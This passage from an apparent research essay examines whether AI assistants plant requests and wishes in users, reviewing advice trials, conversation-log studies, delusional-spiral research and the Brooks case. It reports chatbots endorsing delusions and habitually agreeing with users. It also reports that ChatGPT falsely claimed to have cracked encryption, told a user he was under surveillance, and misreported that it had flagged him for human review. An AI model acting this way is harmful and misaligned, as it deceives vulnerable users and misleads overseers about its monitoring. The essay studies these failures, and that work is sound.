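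Some influences last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

Even a brief shift could matter for requests for change. Someone who talks through a job offer and then immediately asks for help with the acceptance letter is acting while the shift is strongest. An evaluator who asked about their values the next day might find nothing unusual. Participants' opinions of the AI wouldn't help the evaluator detect the shift either, since those who rated it more highly did not clearly shift more than the rest.

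Rahman and colleagues also measured what share of the words in each person's advice appeared in the messages from that person's AI. For comparison, they measured the overlap with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The overlap was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. This comparison would be useful for tracing ideas because it separates what people picked up in their own exchange from the vocabulary that anyone discussing the subject would use.

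### Following advice, and changing what people do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a first version of the trial, with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most participants discussed a personal issue with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, choosing health, careers or relationships as the topic. A control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group.

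A larger version from August 2026 covered 6,474 people and added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that 75–79% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the controls. The rate was above 65% even for advice with serious consequences. After two to three weeks, well-being in the advice groups was no better than in the group that had talked about hobbies.

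These high rates are easy to overinterpret. More than half of the people who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so some participants would probably say yes to this question after almost any conversation. The researchers also can't use the hobby group to estimate what the others would have done unaided. For that, they would have needed people with the same problems who received no advice.

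An experiment with real money gives a very different impression. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest discussed it with no one.

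| Advice | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although people judged the AI far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. The result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the published figures are compatible with AI advice lowering the average donation by about £10 or raising it by about £1. The average can also stay the same when some people give more and others give less.

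The content of the conversations suggests how both studies could be right. The AI endorsed what the user was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amounts it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the model was asked the same question without a user, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. So the users' own views evidently shaped the advice they got.

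If assistants mostly endorse existing plans, people can follow their advice without changing those plans. Suppose 100 people complain of tiredness and an assistant tells each of them to go to bed earlier. Sixty do so because they had already decided to, and another 15 do so because of the advice. All 75 can truthfully report following the advice, but it changed the behavior of only 15.

Other differences between the studies probably contribute. Participants in the advice trial brought their own problems and reported on themselves, while those in the donation study all faced the same unfamiliar choice and researchers recorded their answers. Some advice, such as going to bed earlier, also costs no money to follow. Still, the high rates for serious advice make it unlikely that people in the national trial followed only trivial suggestions. The simplest way to settle this would be to ask people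 before the conversation what they intend to do over the next two weeks, then count only the actions they had not listed.

The donation study also suggests that a user's final choice in a log may resemble the assistant's suggestion because the assistant had adapted to the user first. That may be the better explanation for version B of Mara's conversation, in which she had written that she always gives in.

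### Companions and coaches

Several longer trials of chatbots built to comfort or coach people had quite different results. In Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez's *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (2026), six months' access to an AI mental-health app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations among 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress, and increased healthy behaviours. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, found effects on loneliness and belonging of only 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial with 81 people keeping food diaries, adding a language model to a nutrition chatbot made little or no difference.

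How people feel during a conversation with an AI can be a poor guide to how it affects them over a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which some people talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others talked to one that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this benefit shrank over repeated conversations and didn't lead to better psychological or social health.

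An effect can also last while getting smaller, as in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026). A month after a single session with a chatbot, people scored 9.84 points lower on a scale of breakup distress than they had at the start. The control group scored 7.26 points lower, presumably because distress fades with time. Without the control group, we would have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.84 points instead of the 2.58 it may have added.

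None of these trials can show where a person's goal came from. A person who signs up for a nutrition coach already wants to eat differently, and the trial measures whether the coach helps. The trials do show that some effects last for weeks or months, so it is worth checking whether a suggested goal also lasts.

### A direct test of seeding

A direct test would randomise whether the assistant makes suggestions nobody asked for, count later requests, and measure people's wishes again after a period without the suggestions. None of the trials described above did this. The closest was by Luettgau and colleagues, who randomly told the model to give either actionable or general advice. But their participants had come to discuss a problem, the instruction only slightly changed how many suggestions the model made, and it had no clear effect on whether people followed the advice. The researchers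 also asked about actions, not about later requests to an assistant.

The missing study could work as follows.

1. Before using the assistant, participants rate how much they want each of 30 harmless changes, such as sleeping earlier or being more assertive.
2. Software picks one change that each person rated low. This is their target goal.
3. While the person uses the assistant for everyday tasks, the software waits for a moment when mentioning the target goal would make sense. It then assigns the person at random. In one group, the assistant makes the suggestion once. In the other, it only answers the question.
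4. For the next four weeks, the assistant makes no further personal suggestions to either group. A judge who does not know the groups records whether and when each person asks for help with the target goal.
5. Participants then spend four weeks without the assistant, rate the 30 changes again, and report anything they have done about them.

If the researchers pick a target goal for everyone, the judge can look for the matching request even in the group that never gets the suggestion. They should wait for a suitable moment in both groups to keep them comparable. They should also keep the suggestion out of the assistant's stored memory so that it doesn't come up again.

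The requests and the final ratings would together distinguish several outcomes.

| Requests for help with the target goal | Rating of the goal after the break | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More with the suggestion | Higher with the suggestion | The suggestion produced requests and a lasting wish |
| More with the suggestion | No difference | The wish was temporary, or the suggestion only hastened requests |
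| No difference | Higher with the suggestion | People came to want the change but did not ask the assistant for help |
| No difference | No difference | The suggestion had no detectable effect |

For the second outcome, the timing of the requests would show whether the suggestion had mostly made people ask sooner.

The questionnaire is a weak point because reading a list of 30 goals might lead participants to adopt a few of them. Rahman and colleagues note that asking people to reflect on their values can change them. Researchers could check for this effect by having some participants skip the first questionnaire and having software pick their target goals at random. Goals that people first rated low will also tend to get slightly higher ratings later by chance, but this should happen equally in both groups.

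The size of such a trial depends on how large the effect is. Suppose 4% of people ask for help with the target goal without the suggestion and 12% ask with it. About 180 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the suggestion raises the rate only to 6%, each group needs about 1,900. Because the requests are in the logs, researchers can count everyone they assigned, including people who stop using the assistant. Drop-out is more likely to bias the final ratings. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot, half of the people who left came from the group with the least empathetic version, and only 17% from the group with the most empathetic one. If an unwanted remark about assertiveness also drives people away, those who answer the last questionnaire will be the ones who minded it least.

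## What large collections of real conversations show

Nobody has yet run a randomised trial of seeding, but AI companies hold millions of conversations in which an assistant suggested something and the user later asked for help with it. No team could read that many private chats, and most users would not want people reading theirs, so researchers have a language model read each conversation and label it according to written definitions. A model used this way is called a classifier.

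Sharma and colleagues did this with 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that gives researchers statistics and summaries instead of the chats themselves. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent.
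2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales, each running from "none" through "mild" and "moderate" to "severe".
3. The same model described what the user and the assistant had done in the conversations it rated.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

A classifier can label only what appears in the text. It can detect that the assistant wrote a complete break-up message, that the user had asked "what should I do?", and that the user answered "perfect", but not whether the user sent the message, had been planning to leave for a year, or would think the decision right on a calmer day. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for harm. They compare the assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and explains the illness. That position always carries a potential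 for harm, but actual harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own interest.

They rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential".

| Kind | The risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The assistant's values replace the user's | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to the assistant systematically |
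| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Requests for change probably come up mostly in personal conversations.

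The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, and the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation that humans didn't rate "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

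### Potential for harm and seeding

These rates set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often assistants plant requests in their users. Version A of Mara's conversation would probably rate "none" or "mild" on all three scales, even if the assistant's remark caused her request, because she had not asked the assistant to judge her or run her life.

A conversation can be rated severe even if the assistant didn't raise the idea. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users most often asked for the assistant's judgement, and pushback was rare. The assistant distorted reality mainly by agreeing with what users already believed, and seldom by inventing things.

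Some of the conversations about relationships come closer to seeding. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and the assistant replied that they must leave or should block the other person. Some users then ended relationships based on these replies. If a user who had asked only for an opinion then asked for help with a break-up message, that request could well be assistant-first. But someone who had already decided to leave and wanted support might have written the same messages, and the scales do not distinguish between these two cases.

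### Later regret

Sharma and colleagues found signs from users that the potential had turned into harm, with actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 270 conversations. They found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this would be hard to spot in a single chat.

In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately. They came back to say that the messages did not express what they felt, and the group's summary gives typical phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

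Such regret is good evidence that users now reject what they did, but weaker evidence that the assistant prompted the action. People also regret angry messages they wrote themselves. Many messages in this group led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and users might have considered the same words authentic if they had led to a reconciliation. "It wasn't me" may also refer only to the wording. A woman who wanted to confront her brother but disliked the assistant's draft has a different complaint from one who had never thought of confronting him. An evaluator should check whether the user regrets the wording or the action, then look for who first proposed it.

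Searching for expressions of regret also misses users who still believe what the assistant told them. In a similar group of about 50 cases of reality distortion, users had acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and most still expressed belief in them.

### What approval ratings measure

User ratings follow the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, of actual harm to users' actions or value judgements. A low rating may therefore show that a user noticed a problem, but a user who missed one may still give a high rating.

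If Mara gives her assertiveness plan a thumbs-up, she probably likes it, but her rating is very weak evidence about whether she wanted a plan before the assistant's remark. An evaluator who assumed that requests in highly rated conversations originated with the user would wrongly clear many of the conversations that most need checking. The ratings are also limited evidence of what people prefer, because each applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

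Companies also train models to predict which replies people will prefer, and use those predictions to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. When the model chose the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones changed little. This suggests that training an assistant on the model's preferences would do little to reduce such replies, at least on these prompts.

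### Chat logs from people with delusions

Most Claude.ai conversations are ordinary, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied extreme cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. They used a language model to check each message, with the three before it as context, against 28 definitions called codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient".

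The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though this may be because people who are enjoying a conversation both flirt more and stay longer.

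The individual labels are not very reliable. In a random sample of 280 message-and-code pairs, the model found 49 matches, and most human raters agreed with only 19 of them. Moore and colleagues recommend using the labels to compute broad statistics or to choose messages for people to read.

None of the 28 codes records who introduced a theme. The researchers' short summaries of each case suggest that this varies. One user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. A third asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot responded with "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together.

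#### Influence in both directions

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same support group and other contacts, also from 19 people, to study whether users or chatbots drove the delusions. They had a language model mark every message that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each such message raised the chance of another. For users, the model has this form:

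*log-odds of a delusional user message = baseline + 1.25 · C + 1.01 · U*

C is a running total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and U is the corresponding total for the user's. Each message counts for less as the conversation continues. The coefficients are averages across the 19 people. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, so there are four paths of influence.

| Influence | Immediate strength | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
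|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The chatbot's average influence on the user was 0.38, which means that its earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional user message by about 1.5. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A model that left out the chatbot's effect on users fitted the data significantly worse.

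This is the best available evidence that users and chatbots influence each other, but it doesn't establish causation. Mehta and colleagues call the link temporal dependence, meaning that the chatbot's past messages help to predict the user's next one, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. A sleepless night could make someone write things that the chatbot endorses and also make their later messages more delusional. The labelling might also exaggerate the link. The labelling model saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional.

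The analysis also treats all delusions alike. If a user writes about telepathy after the chatbot has endorsed time travel, the analysis counts that as possible influence, even though the telepathy may be entirely the user's idea. Finding out who mentioned a delusion first would require tracing each theme separately, which neither study did.

### The Brooks transcripts

One long case shows how mixed the answer can be. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The fullest account of who said what is DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional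 spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times investigation. Futurism also reports how the theory got its name.

| Step | Brooks | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Asked for a simple explanation of pi, then said that current models of the world seemed too two-dimensional | Called this "incredibly insightful" |
| Theory | Had a vague idea about "temporal math" | Called it revolutionary and developed it with him |
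| Name | Asked for help choosing one | Settled on "chronoarithmics" with him |
| Uses | Was intrigued, but wanted proof | Said the theory could help with logistics, cryptography and other fields |
| Encryption | Lacked the expertise to check | Claimed that its simulation had cracked standard encryption |
| Warnings | Emailed security experts and government agencies, and telephoned one | Told him to warn people, and drafted the messages |
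| Surveillance | Wondered whether he had drawn unwelcome attention | Said that a security agency was probably watching him |

Brooks supplied the original idea, and ChatGPT told him it was a discovery. ChatGPT also appears to have been first to propose the practical uses and the warnings. However, the journalists read only hundreds of the transcript's 3,000-plus pages and relied partly on AI to search and summarise it, so they could have missed an earlier mention by Brooks.

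The warnings are the strongest example of dependence in the case. Brooks had to believe that encryption was broken before he would warn the authorities about it, and he believed it because ChatGPT had falsely said so. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, states that he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and other work tasks. He probably would not have contacted the US National Security Agency that month without the chatbot's claims.

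Other causes may have contributed to his belief. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that he was using cannabis. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The false claims and the instruction to warn people still came from ChatGPT, and they were improper even if he was manic or would have reached the same conclusion alone.

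Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He then wrote to ChatGPT, "You literally convinced me I was some sort of genius." His regret is stronger evidence than most because the transcript supports it. But the record of who proposed the warnings would be just as good if he had expressed no regret.

When the journalists gave Gemini and Claude up to about 20 messages from the middle of the conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had been sceptical when given the whole story in one message. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports a larger test of this kind, using 677 conversation histories from 18 users, and finds that current models still show behaviours linked to delusional spirals. Because these tests keep the earlier suggestions in place and examine the chatbot's reply, they can't show what Brooks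 would have done without those suggestions.

#### What the safety classifiers flagged

Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), he said that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT "over-validating" Brooks, but that this signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

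These flags are different from the ones ChatGPT described to Brooks. When he wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had sent several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether any automatic flags exist. An evaluator should never treat an assistant's account of its own monitoring as evidence.

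A flag for over-validation would be of limited use in tracing the warnings. It detects excessive praise, including praise for ideas the user raised, and a calm instruction to contact a government agency might contain no such praise.

Memory could further complicate the trace. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* reports the lawsuit's allegation that ChatGPT kept asking Brooks follow-up questions based on memories from earlier conversations. If so, a search that starts with the question about pi may miss relevant earlier conversations.

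### Who ends up in the data

People donate chat logs after deciding that something went wrong. Someone who is glad they took up running at a chatbot's suggestion has no reason to join a support group. Collections of donated logs will therefore contain a far higher proportion of harmful influence than ordinary use does. Moore and colleagues also left out logs without signs of delusion, so we can't tell from their data how often similar conversations end harmlessly. The Brooks case isn't a wholly separate source either, since Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants.

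People who still believe what the chatbot told them are also likely to be missing from the logs. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the logs. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote 90. Loss of insight, or not recognising one's beliefs as delusional, appeared in 60% of the second-hand reports and about 22% of the first-hand ones. The difference may arise because people with little insight are less able to report the problem, though relatives may also write in mainly about the worst cases.

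The questions asked also affect the results. A psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 54.7% of first-hand reports but 8.9% of second-hand ones. The second-hand form had no question about diagnoses, so this gap is weak evidence about the people involved.

Even an analysis of a complete export may miss some of what the user saw. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another answer. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch from each tree. If the assistant made a suggestion in an answer that the user then replaced, the chosen branch could lack that suggestion, and a later request for the same thing would look like the user's own idea.

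#### Rising rates in feedback data

To track changes over a year, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

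The rate may have risen because the people giving feedback changed, rather than because of the new models. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 600 are complaints about basic mistakes, 50 have moderate or severe potential, and 350 are about other things. A better model then halves the complaints, leaving 700 rated conversations. The same 50 now make up 7.1% of the total instead of 5%, although the assistant affects people exactly as before.

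Sharma and colleagues found that users had moved toward riskier subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. That doesn't rule out the explanation above, since a better model would also make fewer mistakes in conversations about relationships. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. The rise was gradual over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

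### Adding a label for seeding

None of these studies counted requests for change, recorded whose idea each one was, or estimated what the user would have done without the assistant's suggestion. The first two would be fairly simple to add to a system like Clio, whose classifier could trace each request to its first mention and label whether the user took up the idea. People would have to check a random sample of all conversations, including those the classifier did not flag.

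The result would be a rate of assistant-first requests, but finding out how many of them were seeded would still take replays or a randomised trial. The company would also need to link each person's conversations, with that person's consent. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their method would miss any suggestion that a user took up in a later one.

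## When legitimate help looks like seeding

A classifier that labelled every assistant-first request would turn up many conversations in which nothing went wrong. Treating them all as suspect depends on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. The assistant suggested a change before the user asked for help with it.
2. The user would not have asked without the suggestion.
3. A request that someone would not have made without the assistant is not really their own.
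4. An assistant that leads people to make requests that are not their own has wronged them.
5. Therefore, the assistant has wronged this user.

A transcript can support premise 1 and a replay can support premise 2, but the conclusion follows only if "their own" changes meaning between premises 3 and 4. If it means that nobody else prompted the request, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 4 is false. People see a doctor because a partner noticed a mole, or take up the cello because a friend lent them one, and nobody has wronged them. If "their own" means that the request fits what the person wants on reflection, premise 4 is plausible, but premise 3 is false, because people can want something on reflection that someone else had to point out.

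Good advice and manipulation can both lead users to make new requests that depend on what the assistant said. Ordinary chat logs contain many harmless examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, had a language model label 491,685 user turns from 128,569 public conversations about coding and writing. It labeled 4.9% of the turns "constructive", meaning that the user elaborated, tested, revised or extended an idea.

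Constructive turns were more likely just after the assistant had explained something. The odds were 1.72 times as high if the user's previous turn had also been constructive, 2.13 times as high if the user had only applied or followed up on an answer, and 2.88 times as high if the user had been passive. Instructions and questions from the assistant were linked to constructive turns less strongly or less consistently. The explanations weren't randomly assigned, and engaged users tended to receive more support of this kind, so the explanations may not have caused all of the difference. But a user who picks up an assistant's idea and works on it is often learning, so a detector that counted this as a sign of seeding would flag many users who were learning.

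A false positive is a request that an evaluator flags as improperly seeded when the assistant's help was legitimate. The evaluator may be wrong about the request's origin, because the user had already expressed the idea in other words, or about its dependence on the suggestion, because the user would have asked anyway. The evaluator may also be right that the request depended on the suggestion but fail to recognize that the suggestion was good advice. Better paraphrase matching reduces errors about origin, and better simulators reduce errors about dependence, but neither stops an evaluator from mistaking good advice for manipulation.

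### Five hard cases

The table gives the likely result of each test in five cases where the help seems legitimate. Nobody has run the tests on these conversations, so the entries are judgements.

| Case | First-mention trace | Replay without the suggestion | Manipulation test | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B: Mara had written that she always gives in | Assistant-first with narrow matching, user-first with broad matching | Small effect, wide bounds | Nothing | The narrow trace |
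| Version C: Mara asked what she should work on | Assistant-first | Strong dependence | Nothing | Treating dependence as wrongdoing |
| A warning about a drug interaction | Assistant-first | Almost complete dependence | Possibly an appeal to fear | The manipulation test |
| A coach who sets goals | Assistant-first | Strong dependence | Possibly repeated pressure | The manipulation test |
| A clarifying question | Assistant-first | Little dependence over a longer period | Nothing | The trace |

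**A need already voiced.** In version B, a narrow trace misses Mara's complaint. A broad trace may attribute too much to her, since someone who always gives in might only want her colleague to stop asking. The replay doesn't settle this because its bounds on the probability of necessity were so wide. It is most accurate to say that Mara raised the problem and the assistant suggested a remedy. Her complaint is good evidence that the suggestion was relevant to her, even if she would never have thought of the remedy.

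**An invited suggestion.** Deleting the suggestion in version C would leave Mara's question unanswered, and a realistic simulated user would ask it again. The evaluator should instead substitute a different answer, such as advice to delegate, and count both requests for an assertiveness plan and requests for a plan of any kind. Suppose requests for an assertiveness plan fall from 60% to 3%, while requests for any plan stay at 60%. This would show that the assistant's answer determined which plan Mara asked for, but not whether she asked for one.

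**A drug warning.** A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for a schedule for taking ibuprofen while he trains for a race. The assistant replies that the combination can cause serious bleeding and suggests that he talk to a pharmacist before taking any. He then asks for a new training plan that is easier on his knee. He almost certainly would not have asked for this without the warning, so the request is probably the most strongly seeded of the five. It is also the case where saying nothing would have been worst. A detector that looks for appeals to fear may flag the warning because it mentions bleeding. To avoid this error, the detector has to check whether the alarming statement is true and proportionate to the risk.

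A woman subscribes to an AI running coach. It tells her to add strength training and reminds her every Monday until she asks for a programme. A test that penalises repeating an ignored suggestion would wrongly flag these reminders, which are part of what she pays for. But she probably hasn't agreed to let the coach recommend its own supplements.

Those limits can be narrow. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 annotators to judge 8,000 responses from AI agents that could offer unrequested help in simulated email, calendar and other apps. In one scenario, the agent had permission to send a family member a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent that message, and the annotator accepted it. Another added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator rejected as excessive. For the running coach, an evaluator would need to see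 the sign-up page as well as the transcript.

**A clarifying question.** A man asks for help with his evenings. The assistant asks whether he wants more rest or more time with friends, and he replies, "Friends. Help me plan something for Thursdays." In a trace, "friends" first appears in the assistant's turn, but he would probably have said the same thing if the assistant had skipped the question and drafted a plan full of early nights. Questions can still steer people. "Do you want to stop letting everyone walk over you?" is a suggestion phrased as a question. An evaluator can check for steering by changing the options or their order and seeing whether the answers change.

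### Wishes people recognise when they see them

The clarifying question assumes that the man knows what he wants. In February 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced DiscoverLLM, a method for training models to help users who don't yet know what they want.

Let I(t) be the set of wishes a simulated user has formed by turn t. Let R(t) be the set of refinements the user has not formed but would adopt if the assistant raised them. After each reply, the user's wishes become:

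*I(t + 1) = I(t) ∪ {wishes in R(t) that the reply engages}*

An assistant engages a wish by asking about it directly or showing an example that satisfies it. The user can only ask for things in I(t). The wishes form a tree, so someone who wants a poem about an animal has to discover "a pet" before "a cat". After enough related examples that nearly satisfy a wish, it becomes "emerging", and the user can hint at it but can't yet state it.

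To build each tree, a language model listed the features of a finished story, article or drawing and made them gradually more abstract. The reward for a reply is one point for each newly discovered wish, minus up to one point for excessive length. Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small models, based on Llama and Qwen.

The gains were moderate and uneven. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2% for discovering wishes, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only a helpful prompt. In technical writing, training did not improve Llama's score (49.0%, compared with 49.1% before). Simply prompting Llama to help users discover their wishes lowered its score in all three kinds of task, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Someone with an unformed wish may need to see options, and an assistant that offers options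 will produce assistant-first requests.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, which supports the assumption that wishes mostly become more specific during a short writing task.

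Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". They may have been right, but people could easily say the same about a preference the model had given them. In the earlier experiment on AI and memory, participants were particularly bad at remembering that an idea had come from a chatbot when they had written it up themselves.

### Why discovery and seeding can leave the same log

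Suppose two people send exactly the messages in version A. One already leans toward being more assertive but has never put it into words, so the goal is in R(t). The other doesn't, and adopts the goal because the assistant sounds confident. In both logs, the goal is absent from the user's early messages, appears in the assistant's remark, and then appears in the user's request.

An evaluator who starts with some odds that this was discovery would update them as follows:

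*odds after reading the log = odds before × P(log | discovery) ÷ P(log | created wish)*

If both kinds of user are equally likely to produce this log, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the log can't help us tell them apart. Replaying the conversation without the assistant's suggestion doesn't help either, because neither user would have made the request without it. Both requests are seeded, and they differ only in whether the wish matched something the user already cared about.

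Replacing the suggestion with a different one could separate them. The figures below are invented.

| | Assistant suggests assertiveness | Assistant suggests delegating | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users discovering a wish | 40% ask for help with it | 4% ask for help with it | 2% ask for help with either |
| Users adopting whatever the assistant names | 40% ask for help with it | 38% ask for help with it | 2% ask for help with either |

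People who are discovering a wish they already had should be more selective than people who adopt whatever they hear. Testing this requires giving real users different suggestions at random, because simulated users who agree too readily would make discovered wishes look as if the assistant had created them. The test also works only for groups, and some people may lean toward both suggested goals.

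#### Can a latent wish excuse any suggestion?

One objection to this model is that it can be used to excuse any assistant. Whatever suggestion a user takes up, the company can say the user already wanted it, and nobody can inspect R(t) to prove otherwise.

The objection is right about claims someone makes after seeing the user's response. A claim made beforehand is riskier for the company, because it predicts which suggestions the user will turn down. Under the tree, an assistant also can't defend a jump from the wording of an email to a £400 course by saying the user was about to discover a wish for the course, unless she had formed some broader wish that leads to it.

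For life goals, however, the broader wish can be so vague that it rules out almost nothing. A wish to be happier at work could lead to assertiveness training, a transfer or a resignation letter. People may also have real latent wishes that they would rather not act on. A man who has given up gambling may still strongly want to gamble, and an assistant that mentions a casino reveals that desire but does not help him. So a latent wish is at most a partial defence against the charge of seeding.

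Kim and colleagues avoid the problem in training by fixing the tree before the conversation starts and giving no reward for suggestions outside it. A company training on real conversations has no such tree. If it rewards the assistant whenever a user voices a new wish, it rewards creating wishes as much as discovering them.

The evidence on Baidu's suggested questions has a similar weakness. Over the whole project, Li and colleagues raised the share of suggestions that met their annotators' standards for relevance, usefulness and variety from 62.15% to 86.10%. The suggestions therefore probably improved, but the annotators' ratings are no better than clicks at showing whether users already had the questions in mind.

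### Evidence that could separate help from steering

Since a request and its origin aren't enough, an evaluator needs other evidence about the user's wishes and the assistant's conduct.

| Evidence | Suggests legitimate help | Suggests improper seeding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's earlier words | The user had described the problem | The user had said they did not want the change | People leave much of what they think out of a chat |
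| Revisions | The user reshapes the suggestion to fit their life | The user copies it unchanged, including details that don't fit | People also negotiate details of things they were pushed into |
| Repetition after a refusal | The assistant drops the subject | The assistant brings it back without a new reason | Coaches and safety warnings may need to repeat themselves |
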